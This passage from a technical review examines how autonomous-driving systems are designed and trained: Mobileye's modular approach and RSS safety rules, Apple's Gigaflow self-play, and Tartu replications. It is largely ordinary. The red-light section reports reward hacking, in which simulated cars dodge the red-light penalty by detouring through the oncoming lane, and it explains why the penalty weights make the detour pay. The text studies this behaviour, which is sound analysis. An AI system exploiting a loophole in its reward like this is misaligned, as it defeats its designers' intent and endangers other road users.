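They published videos of the results but no success rates, crash counts or comparison with another method. The simulator, planner, sensing software and driving data were proprietary, and they say the test should count as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. The test suggests that the parts can work together and produce plausible merges, but we can't tell from it whether self-play improved on imitation, whether the option graph sped up training, or how often the constraints prevented a crash.

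The planner's hard constraints also do not fully guarantee safety. Its path covers one second, but a car travelling at 16 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. A path could therefore be clear for that second and still lead to a position from which a crash is unavoidable. The check also depends on predictions of where the other cars will be.

### Two further arguments for separate parts

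The case for dividing a driving system also rests on how much data it needs. In an end-to-end system, a single network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, compare this with a system of separate modules that each have a clear meaning, such as one that detects vehicles. To confirm that an end-to-end system fails no more than once in N examples, an engineer has to test it on roughly N examples. With separate modules, a dangerous failure may require several things to go wrong together. For instance, the camera misses a vehicle, the radar misses it too, and the vehicle is directly ahead. If these T events are nearly independent,

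P(failure) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

where z₁ to z_T are the events and c limits how much the earlier ones can raise the chance of the next. With three events of probability one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, some 23 million examples without a failure would establish all three probabilities with 99 per cent confidence. Testing an end-to-end system to the same standard would take on the order of 10¹⁸.

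Nearly all of this saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. But heavy rain can blind a camera and degrade a radar at the same time. If the radar also fails in one of every ten camera failures, the two fail together once in 10 million examples, rather than the once in a trillion expected if their failures were independent. Checking the assumption directly requires looking for those joint failures, which takes about as much data as the method was supposed to save.

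Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have to account for failures that happen when every module works. They compare these to a tyre exploding and assume they are very rare. At a merge, though, both drivers may see everything correctly and still decide to go first. The two researchers' argument therefore supports separate modules for perception much better than it supports a divided approach to negotiation.

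In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah tested whether dividing a problem makes training faster. Each example was a set of k small images, each showing a straight line that sloped up or down. The correct answer was +1 if an even number of lines sloped down and −1 if an odd number did. One network gave each image a score, and a second network combined the scores. The end-to-end version learned only from the final answer, while the divided version also learned from the correct slope of each line.

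The divided version quickly reached a good solution for every number of images (k) tested, with 2,500 training steps. The end-to-end version, given 20,000 steps, succeeded with one or two images but made no progress with three or more. Changing a single slope flips the answer, so a network that can read only one of three lines gives the right answer only half the time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the useful signal in the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) shrinks exponentially as k grows. In their measurements, noise almost completely hid this signal when there were three or more images.

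The experiment shows that the final outcome alone can be useless as a training signal even when each part of the problem is easy. But the puzzle is an extreme case, because a partly correct solution receives no reward. A car that holds its lane but misjudges a gap usually gets further than one that can do neither, so a driving reward tends to give more guidance. The divided version of the puzzle also had labels that the other version lacked. Whether driving poses the same problem depends on how much reward a partly competent driver can get.

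### Rules for a safe distance

Mobileye next replaced the one-second constraints with a general set of rules. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and think society would expect one per billion from machines. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software, so they want a proof of safety instead.

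Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. No proof can guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS gives a mathematical form to the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under RSS, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given. It must also be careful where it can't see, and avoid any accident it can without causing another.

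The first rule requires a minimum distance from the car in front:

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at b_min or more. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels before it stops.

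Suppose both cars are driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). As illustrative values, take a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. Then

d_min = 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 metres

or about 2.3 seconds of driving. The aggressive simulated drivers in the motorway study by Toghi and colleagues wanted a gap of only 13.5 metres at this speed.

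If the distance becomes too short, the rear car must brake once the response time has passed, and keep braking until the distance is safe again. The proof works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance stops being safe, the definition guarantees that the required braking is enough to prevent a collision, and the car can't start again after stopping until it has room. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently supports this part of the model. It reports a proof in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that cars following the lengthwise rules don't collide.

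RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. The car calculates the required response to each neighbour separately and follows the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic, and the definitions ensure that the responses never contradict each other.

The rules also settle part of the coordination where roads meet. The road layout gives one route priority, so the agents don't have to learn a convention for who goes first. But a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to stop.

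### What the guarantee leaves out

There are no collisions if every road user follows the rules. A car that follows them when others don't can still be in a crash, but it won't have caused it. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian with a red light steps off the pavement when an approaching car is too close to stop. The car hits the pedestrian but isn't responsible, so the model allows it to approach the crossing at normal speed.

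The proof also depends on what other drivers do. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the rear car may hit it despite obeying the rule. Where the self-driving car can't see, it may assume that no hidden vehicle is going unreasonably fast and that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. These assumptions are sensible for human drivers too, but each will sometimes be wrong.

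The planning proof assumes accurate perception. A car that doesn't detect a lorry can't keep a safe distance from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors separately, using at least two independent systems to detect each object, which relies again on the independence assumption from the 2016 argument. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car itself under limited conditions, includes such a check. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the system computes safety constraints from each sensor channel separately and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of them. Presumably this prevents one faulty sensor from triggering the fallback, but it also means that a hazard visible to only one sensor won't trigger it. The main driving channel, which combines all the sensors, has to deal with that hazard.

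### The objection that the rules are too cautious

At the distances in the example, a car 4.5 metres long that wants to merge at the same speed as the traffic needs 58 metres in front and 58 behind, or a gap of about 121 metres. If the other drivers keep two seconds apart, the gaps are only 50 metres. The car would have to wait for someone to make room, while many human drivers would squeeze in. In such traffic, the safety rule would determine when the car merges and the learned policy would have little influence, as we would expect from Glukhov's argument about tight constraints.

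Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise the danger. They reject a stricter rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to react, because that car would block traffic. They also note that the parameters control the trade-off. If the rear car in the example can brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe distance falls from 58 metres to 30. If it can brake only at 4 and must allow for the front car stopping instantly, the distance rises to 97 metres. The researchers want regulators to set these values, with different ones for robotic cars, which usually react faster, and for wet or icy roads.

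So the designer still has to trade safety against progress when choosing the braking limits, as when setting the size of a crash penalty. But the limits have a physical meaning, and people can measure how hard cars brake and debate what a driver should expect. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the rules as an attempt to separate acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and notes that the boundary depends on what each society accepts. Limits that suit one city may leave a car stuck in another.

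### The case for learning more of it

AlphaZero's success at Go without a hand-made division of the game suggests an objection to the option graph. In the double merge, the network can choose to give way, take the way or keep its distance, but it can't discover a form of negotiation that the designers left out, such as flashing the headlights. An end-to-end learner that controls the lights might discover it.

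Another drawback of dividing the task is that intermediate results need labels. Even the two Mobileye-linked papers that argue for separate parts acknowledge that end-to-end training needs no such labels, and *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* adds that it needs less prior knowledge and may allow more expressive networks. The variance argument is also somewhat weaker now that simulation is cheaper. Self-play on a much larger scale has since produced policies that rarely crash in simulation, without a hand-written planner to enforce safety.

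Developers of end-to-end systems also use safety layers. According to Techtime's *NVIDIA's Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*, NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo sends its path to a conventional control layer that handles safety constraints. *Argus* (2025) gives end-to-end systems a monitor that watches for hazards as the car drives, responds to them and then lets normal driving resume. It criticises earlier fallback methods for concentrating on emergency responses, such as parking the car, when a system should be able to get through the hazard and continue. Even with these safety layers, both designs leave far more to learning than an option graph does.

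### Mobileye's system in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye still divides the task. Its July 2025 post, *Compound AI*, contrasts the company's approach with systems designed to learn the whole task, from camera images to vehicle control. Mobileye's system has separate components for sensing, planning and acting, each with one or more AI models. An undated company page, *Driving the physical AI evolution*, lists "mathematical safety models" alongside a learned driving policy.

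The learned part now depends heavily on self-play. In January 2026, Mobileye described a training method called Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI) in *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026). ACI places simulated cars, buses, pedestrians and other road users on maps of real roads, each with millions of possible ways to behave. The simulator represents what the sensors would report, such as the positions of other vehicles, without producing realistic images. Engineers can also make rare, dangerous situations much more common in the simulation, which is one way to address the variance problem.

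On an earnings call later that month, Mobileye said it uses ACI to train its planning engine because planning needs far more data than perception, since a car's actions change what other road users do (AllMind AI, *MBLY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, transcript). Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Shashua, then chief executive, described driving as decision-making in a social environment. The car therefore still learns to negotiate, as it did in the 2016 demonstration.

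Two layers divide the work on the road. A fast layer, which includes the formal safety rules, runs many times a second and controls the car. A slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes and advises the planner, but doesn't steer or output paths. In an example from Schwiger, a police officer blocks a lane and signals the car to wait. The fast layer will avoid hitting the officer, while the slow one can recognise the signal as an instruction. It might then advise the planner to drive more conservatively or yield more readily.

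Mobileye says that its simulators can produce a billion hours of driving overnight. At that rate, the 69 million hours in the variance example would take less than a tenth of a night. By the same calculation, with an accident probability of one in a billion and a penalty of 10 billion, estimating the average return of a single policy once would take 69 billion hours, or 69 nights. Simulation at this scale has therefore made the problem much smaller, though not for the very low accident rates that the company has in mind.

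More hours of simulation also can't correct for a simulator that misrepresents how people drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves argued in 2017 that a simulator could predict one policy's accident rate accurately and still fail to show that a new policy confuses human drivers. Keeping the safety rules outside training limits the damage from such errors, but it doesn't ensure that people will understand how the car negotiates.

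Mobileye's announcements include no crash or success rates for policies trained with ACI, but evidence from the road may come soon. In June 2026, the company announced its own robotaxi service in a large American city, starting with about 100 vehicles in 2027, according to CNA's *Mobileye to launch robotaxi business in US next year* (2026). Shashua, the outgoing chief executive, also expects a first commercial launch with Volkswagen in Florida by the end of 2026. Globes' *Only Tesla and Mobileye have both autonomous vehicles and robots* reports that he told journalists the company was "very close to taking out the driver".

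## Self-play driving at large scale

Mobileye doesn't publish crash rates for its self-play policies, but a team at Apple has published them for its own. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic. They used no recordings of human drivers, no solo training stage, and no hand-written planner or safety rule. Each car maximised only its own reward. In a later simulated test, the trained cars drove about 3 million km between incidents. Silver and colleagues expected abilities to emerge from reward in rich environments, and this experiment used a much richer environment and far more experience than the merging studies of 2021.

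### One policy for every road user

The team's simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The roads come from eight CARLA maps with 136 km of lanes in total, which the simulator stretches, shears and flips into 128 variants. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination, often through one to three waypoints. Jams, merges and blocked junctions arise because the cars get in each other's way; the designers don't script any encounters.

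An hour of computing produces 42 years of driving. The full training run took less than ten days and produced about 9,500 years (83 million hours) of driving, roughly 40,000 times as much as CoPO's cars had. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000.

A single neural network with about 3 million weights controls every road user. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses one of 12 adjustments to the vehicle's forward and sideways acceleration, so it handles the fine control that Toghi and colleagues left to a hand-written controller. It receives the vehicle's own state, the nearby lanes, road edges and signals, and the positions and speeds of the 20 nearest road users, but no information about where they are going. It has no memory of earlier moments and doesn't search through possible plans. The designers supply the route through a shortest-path algorithm, which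 gives the network the distances from points on the surrounding lanes to the next waypoint.

The vehicle's dimensions are also an input, which lets the same network control anything from a pedestrian to a truck.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues train the network with PPO, alongside a critic of the same size. Most traffic is routine, and the critic soon predicts it so well that the network can learn little more from it. The algorithm therefore discards every step whose advantage is below 1 per cent of the recent maximum, which removes about 80 per cent of the data and more than doubles the speed of training. In smaller runs, cars trained without this filter drove worse and missed up to 5 per cent of their goals in the time allowed.

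### What each term of the reward prescribes

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic. It is easy to compute, but it has ten terms, most with weights that vary between agents.

| Term | Effect on the reward | Range of the weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint and for the destination | Fixed |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
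| Comfort | −α per step for each of hard acceleration or braking, hard cornering and jerky control | 0 to 0.1 |
| Direction | Penalty for facing or driving against the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane position | Penalty that grows with distance from a preferred line in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Movement | +0.0025 per second for driving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Fixed |
| Reversing | −α per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
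| Red light | −α for crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when standing still | Fixed |

The reward terms for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road are based on outcomes. Comfort is also an outcome for anyone inside the car, and the red-light term reflects a law. The terms for direction, lane position, movement and reversing are shaping terms because they reward a way of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the movement bonus speeds up early training and helps the cars avoid gridlock.

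Under the settings the team used for its most careful test drivers, a car that stays a metre from its preferred line loses about 0.004 points a second, so it takes more than four minutes to lose what it gains from one waypoint. A car driving against the lane at 10 metres per second loses about 0.28 points a second, which cancels out a waypoint in under four seconds. The reward therefore sets one convention in advance, which is the side of the road to drive on.

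But no term rewards a car for giving way, leaving a gap or taking turns. No term counts another driver's reward either, so every agent has a social value orientation of 0°. The reward is therefore more specific about control than about coordination. Toghi and colleagues' reward was the reverse, combining plain terms for distance and speed with a special bonus for the merge.

Each agent draws its own reward weights at the start of an episode. An agent with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point if it crashes at 10 metres per second, while one with a weight of 3 loses 4. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive into oncoming traffic. The same network controls every agent, but it receives only the weights of the agent it is controlling, so it has to drive without information about the other drivers' priorities. The designers also make up to 5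 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

After training, an operator can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network. The designer still has to choose the ranges of the weights before training and their final values afterwards. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* lists the search for these settings as a practical drawback of the method, along with the amount of training it needs.

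The designers also had to adapt the simulated world to the reward. Future rewards are discounted, so an agent loses value by waiting. Suppose the rest of a journey is worth 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 60-second wait at a red light reduces that to about 8.2, a loss of 1.8 points. The penalty for running the light is at most 1 point, so the car would score higher by running it. A 10-second wait loses only about 0.3 points. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds during training. The trained cars also wait at longer lights, which the team attributes to the cars reacting only to the current situation.

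### Benchmark scores and what they measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three established driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without further training. CARLA's routes are 1 to 3 km long and include staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. The nuPlan and Waymax tests last 8 to 14 seconds. They start from traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but simulated drivers then control the other cars.

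| Benchmark | Best earlier system | Gigaflow policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, Val14 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The CARLA scores for earlier systems come from the team's own reruns. Waymax has no overall score, so the team made one from the distance driven and the share of scenes in which the car neither collided nor left the road. The difference is still clear from collision rates alone. The Gigaflow policy collided in 0.43 per cent of the Waymax scenes, compared with 4.59 per cent for the best earlier system.

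The team reviewed all the collisions in nuPlan and Waymax. It attributed all 15 in nuPlan to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. It considered only 5 of the 187 in Waymax both avoidable and the policy's fault. The developers made these judgements themselves, although they published videos of the failures.

The scores show that a policy trained only on synthetic maps can handle unfamiliar roads and drivers. They are weaker evidence of coordination, at least in nuPlan. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a simple planner can largely solve Val14 by following its lane and checking for collisions. One such planner, PDM, cannot change lanes but scored 92.1, less than two points below Gigaflow.

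### How merging emerged

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built two more scenes to study coordination, in which the same policy drives every car. In the first, an obstruction closes all but one lane of a motorway. The team saved copies of the policy during training and ran each copy through the scene 100 times.

| Steps of experience | Behaviour at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
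| 1 billion | Cars drive forward and avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | Cars begin to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Cars in the left lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | All cars get through, with no incidents |

In the second scene, road closures force three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. At first the cars managed only the right turn. Later they learned to turn left across traffic and to make U-turns. They succeeded reliably only after a trillion steps, the full length of training.

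At the bottleneck, the cars learned to control their own motion before they learned to merge. CM3 imposes this order by training in stages, but here it emerged without them. The experiment didn't test whether solo practice would have shortened training.

Gigaflow's selfish cars learned to merge, while Toghi and colleagues' egoistic cars mostly left the merging driver stranded. This may be because Gigaflow's cars can stop and wait for a better gap and, as in CoPO, a driver who refuses to make room risks being in the collision. CoPO's selfish cars faced the same risk but coordinated much less reliably. Gigaflow's cars had far more experience and a more detailed reward, and either could explain why they coordinated more reliably.

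### Three million kilometres between incidents

For the long test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 cars in each world and gave them the same cautious weights. They removed the random disturbances from the vehicles' movement, used regular traffic lights and increased the decision rate to 15 per second. They also made each car perceive vehicles as 10 cm larger on every side. On average, a car drove for 17.5 years, or just over 3 million km, before it hit something or left the road.

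The team compares this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and 24,800 km per crash in one study of San Francisco. The simulated cars drove much farther between crashes, but they had exact information about their surroundings and met only careful copies of themselves. The result shows that selfish agents can share a simulated city with hardly any accidents, but it doesn't measure how often the same policy would crash among people.

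The result also bears on whether learners can deal with rare accidents. In the earlier variance example, estimating a single average return took 69 million hours of driving. Gigaflow's entire training run was only slightly longer, so the amount of experience can't fully explain the result.

Gigaflow's crash penalties were also small by comparison. Even the most cautious agent loses only 4 points for a crash at 10 metres per second. If waypoints are 100 metres apart, the car earns those points back in 400 metres, not counting any rewards it loses because of the crash. Knox and colleagues examined a reward function for driving through a crowd, and its break-even distance was 1.02 km per crash, so Gigaflow's is more lenient by this measure. Yet Gigaflow's trained cars drove millions of times further per crash than their break-even distance.

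Small penalties probably sufficed because the cars usually had to give up very little to avoid a crash. A car about to hit another can avoid a 4-point penalty by braking, which delays it by a second. It can learn this by comparing actions in that situation, without estimating the average return of a million trips. The critic helps by learning to predict trouble before impact. When the team tested it on a stretch of road, it gave low values to positions where a car was cornering too fast or closing quickly on another vehicle. Dense traffic and erratic drivers create many such moments, and the filter discards much of the uneventful driving between them.

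This works only for dangers that the cars meet often enough. At one incident per 3 million km, the whole training run would contain about 530 incidents. The real number was surely higher, because training was more chaotic than the test. But the run was still far too short for the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for machines, one fatal accident per billion hours. A billion hours is 12 times as long as all of Gigaflow's training. The small penalty for a crash would also matter again if safety required giving up a lot of progress.

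### A simple reward against a complex one

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues didn't publish a policy trained without the shaping terms. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (May 2026) comes closest to that comparison, with two policies that have the same architecture and training method but different rewards. The simple reward covers only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The complex one adds nearly all of Gigaflow's other terms, with fixed weights. Both policies trained through self-play in PufferDrive, an open simulator, for 100 billion steps, a tenth of Gigaflow's total.

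The main test uses 1,000 scenes selected from Waymo's recordings because they involve a lot of interaction, such as merges and blocked lanes. The table gives the results for the simple reward. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers come from a third network, trained like Gigaflow's, with variable weights.

| Other drivers | At-fault collisions (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5 | 96.9 |
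| Aggressive | 0.9 | 96.2 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 88.8 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0 | 80.2 |
| Cautious | 5.9 | 76.0 |

The first row is good evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Without any shaping, the cars learned to drive and coordinate well enough to succeed in nearly all of these scenes, as long as everyone else drove the same way. They had more trouble with unfamiliar drivers, and collided most often with the cautious ones. Like Valiente and colleagues' cars, they seem to have learned to rely on the kind of driver they trained with.

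The complex reward did not solve this problem or make the cars safer among drivers they hadn't trained with. Its policy also rarely collided with copies of itself but collided more often with cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, and the gap was even wider than with the simple reward. With either reward, further training brought no steady improvement against that model. The complex reward adds shaping terms but also has heavier base penalties for colliding and leaving the road, so we can't tell whether the wider gap comes from the shaping terms or the penalties.

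The simple reward did reduce driving quality. It does not include comfort, and its policy scored between 25 and 29 out of 100 for comfort in the interactive scenes. A simple-reward policy trained on nuPlan's maps scored 67.2 on Val14, well below Gigaflow's 93.8, although it avoided at-fault collisions in 91 per cent of scenes. Poor comfort and driving too close to other vehicles account for much of the lost score. Passengers would care about both, so a reward that omits comfort is too narrow a measure of success.

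*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also tests a divided system. PDM, the rule-based planner, generates 15 possible paths and normally follows the best one. If all 15 would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the system switches to the simple-reward policy, simulates its eight most likely actions for one second each and chooses the best. Against the Intelligent Driver Model, the rules cut at-fault collisions from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent, but they also left the car stuck more often, and the share of goals reached fell from 80.2 to 66.7 per cent.

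### What emerged in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach for eventual use on the city's streets. They used PufferDrive and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Their reward has similar terms to Gigaflow's, and its weights also vary between agents. They trained two networks for 8 to 10 days each on one graphics processor. The first, a Transformer, can relate every observed object to every other and trained on 57 years of driving experience. The second, a Deep Sets network, has a design closer to Gigaflow's and trained on 630 years.

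Both did much worse than Gigaflow in CARLA. The table shows results on the Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes. Lower is better in the last four rows.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Route completed (%) | 56 | 84 | 97 |
| Rate of collisions with vehicles | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rate of red-light violations | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Rate of stop-sign violations | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
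| Rate of leaving the route | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, with less than 1 per cent of the training experience. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. In Waymax it collided in 2.20 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow. Its networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the smaller scale may explain part of the gap. Gigaflow also had the advantage of training on variants of CARLA's own maps.

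Sisask and colleagues examined which traffic rules the Transformer had learned. They placed cars in the wrong lane ahead of a turn in 128 scenes, and in all but one the car moved to the correct lane before turning. It often changed lanes only one to three seconds before a left turn. The reward has no term for turning lanes, so this rule emerged from the other terms, presumably because turning from the wrong lane tends to cause collisions.

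The cars learned to settle who goes first at junctions, but not by the priority rule that human drivers follow. In 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59 per cent of cases. When the team hid the stop lines from the network, the outcome changed in only one scene. A human driver on the side road might therefore wait for a car that is slowing down to let them go. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this kind of divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

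The car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car let them go first in 85 per cent of cases, usually by passing behind them, and drove in front of them in the other 15 per cent. The reward penalises collisions with other vehicles but does not cover yielding to pedestrians. The network also receives no label distinguishing pedestrians from vehicles, because the team's real perception system doesn't provide one.

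### Red lights and stop signs

Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward if it crosses that line. Some cars entered the junction without a penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane.

The weights used in the evaluation help to explain why this can increase an agent's reward. The penalty for crossing the line on red is 1 point. The penalty for driving against the lane is about 0.25 points a second, so a two-second detour loses half as many points as running the light. Under Gigaflow's cautious settings, the same detour at 10 metres per second would lose about 0.55 points, which is hardly more. Sisask and colleagues also find it puzzling that Gigaflow had so few violations with such a similar reward.

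They reviewed 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16 per cent to this trick. Most of the rest came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The team proposes an additional penalty for driving through a junction on red, which would probably remove the loophole. But this is also an example of the problem Glukhov describes, in which a designer has to keep adding rules as the agent finds ways around the old ones.

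The stop-sign violations have a simpler cause. The reward gives cars no reason to stop. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the team treated them all as yield signs and set no penalty for crossing the line. In 62 per cent of 117 violations, the car had no one to give way to. In another 24 per cent it yielded, but stopped before or beyond the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The obvious remedy is to reward yielding, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

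Gigaflow's cars almost never ran stop signs in CARLA, but stopping at them may not be an emergent skill either. The main text of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' paper lists a penalty for running stop signs, while the appendix describes a penalty only for running red lights.

The Tartu study also shows how much a car's safety depends on the other driver. Each agent drew a collision weight between 0 and 1. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one of the two vehicles had a weight below 0.1, although only 19 per cent of random pairs include such a vehicle. When one driver had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference, so a careful car could do little to protect itself from a careless one. Gigaflow's 3 million km came from traffic in which every driver was careful, and the Tartu result suggests that the distance would be much shorter if some drivers were careless.

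### From one simulator to another, and to the road

More varied roads can make self-play policies safer among unfamiliar drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports collision rates for policies trained on different numbers of maps, without human data. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a policy trained on 10 maps collided in 46.6 per cent of tests. With 1,000 maps the rate was 10.1 per cent, and with 50,000 it was 7.6 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 maps, and even the lowest rate is far too high for a real car.

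None of these policies has driven on a public road in the published tests. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait until such a policy has been transferred to it. Their simulated cars also receive the positions of other vehicles directly, and the team suggests adding realistic camera images to the simulation as a next step.

The Tartu policies were hard to transfer even between simulators. Early versions made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Sisask and colleagues solved this by varying how strongly each training vehicle responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the network this information. They still assume that the car detects every object perfectly, and they expect to have to train a policy with hidden objects and detection errors before they can use it in Tartu.

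## Coordinating with human drivers after self-play

Cars trained through self-play can learn a convention that works with copies of themselves but fails with other drivers. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for only one. As in the earlier merge example, going first earns 2, going second 1, a stand-off 0 and a collision −10. One network drives both cars in training and can tell which side it is on. It could equally well learn that the car on the left goes first or that the car on the right does, since either convention earns each car 1.5 on average over the two sides.

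Suppose a car from a "left goes" training run meets one from a "right goes" run. If the "left goes" car is on the left, both cars go and each loses 10. If it is on the right, both yield and earn 0. Each car averages −5 across the two positions, although it earned the highest possible average in training. Counting the other driver's reward, as Toghi and colleagues do, wouldn't help, because both conventions give the pair the same total.

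### One optimal value, two conventions

Silver and colleagues argue that reward maximisation has a unique optimal value, whereas a game can have equilibria with different values. In the example, the optimal value is unique for a single learner whose partners follow a fixed rule. If every other driver follows "left goes", the learner can earn at most 1.5 on average, by following the same rule. If they all follow "right goes", the maximum is still 1.5, but the learner has to follow "right goes" to earn it. In either case, the learner can find out from its reward which rule to follow.

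Self-play also creates the network's partners, and they follow whichever rule the network begins to favour, so the reward can't correct the choice. The best average is still 1.5, but two incompatible policies reach it, so the optimal value doesn't determine which behaviour a stranger will meet at the gap.

Silver and colleagues also expect an agent to hedge if it can't tell which strategies the others follow. Suppose half of all drivers follow each rule. A "left goes" car then averages (1.5 − 5)/2 = −1.75, while a car that always yields averages 0.5, because half of the drivers it meets go first. But if every car yielded, none would ever go and all would earn nothing, so self-play would train this caution away.

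The argument that reward produces social intelligence applies to environments that contain other agents to understand, such as animals or humans. In self-play, the simulator contains only copies of the driving agent, not the human drivers whose conventions the car will need.

### Mixing cars from different training runs

Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (*Nocturne*, 2022) looked for clashing conventions in a driving simulator of the same name. Each scene begins with traffic that a Waymo car recorded. A simulated car has 8 seconds to match the final position, speed and heading of the human driver it replaces. It sees only a 120-degree cone, and other vehicles can block its view.

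Vinitsky and colleagues trained the same policy five times with different random seeds. For every pair of runs, they took half the cars from each and tested them together in the same 100 scenes. They found no sign that the mixed groups did worse than cars from a single run.

However, they warn that the problem may appear in more capable agents. Cars that can't yet get through an encounter have few conventions that could conflict. The best cars reached the goal only 71.7 per cent of the time, and 20.3 per cent hit another vehicle or the edge of the road. About a quarter of the vehicles had a recorded path that crossed another vehicle's, and failures rose steeply with the number of crossings.

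The goals may also have helped the cars agree on who should go first. A human driver who waited at a junction usually ends the scene at a different speed from one who went straight through, so a car's target speed could indicate whether it should wait. When Vinitsky and colleagues removed the target speed, the collision rate rose to 29.3 per cent and the share of goals reached fell to 64.9 per cent. They didn't repeat the mixing test without the target speed.

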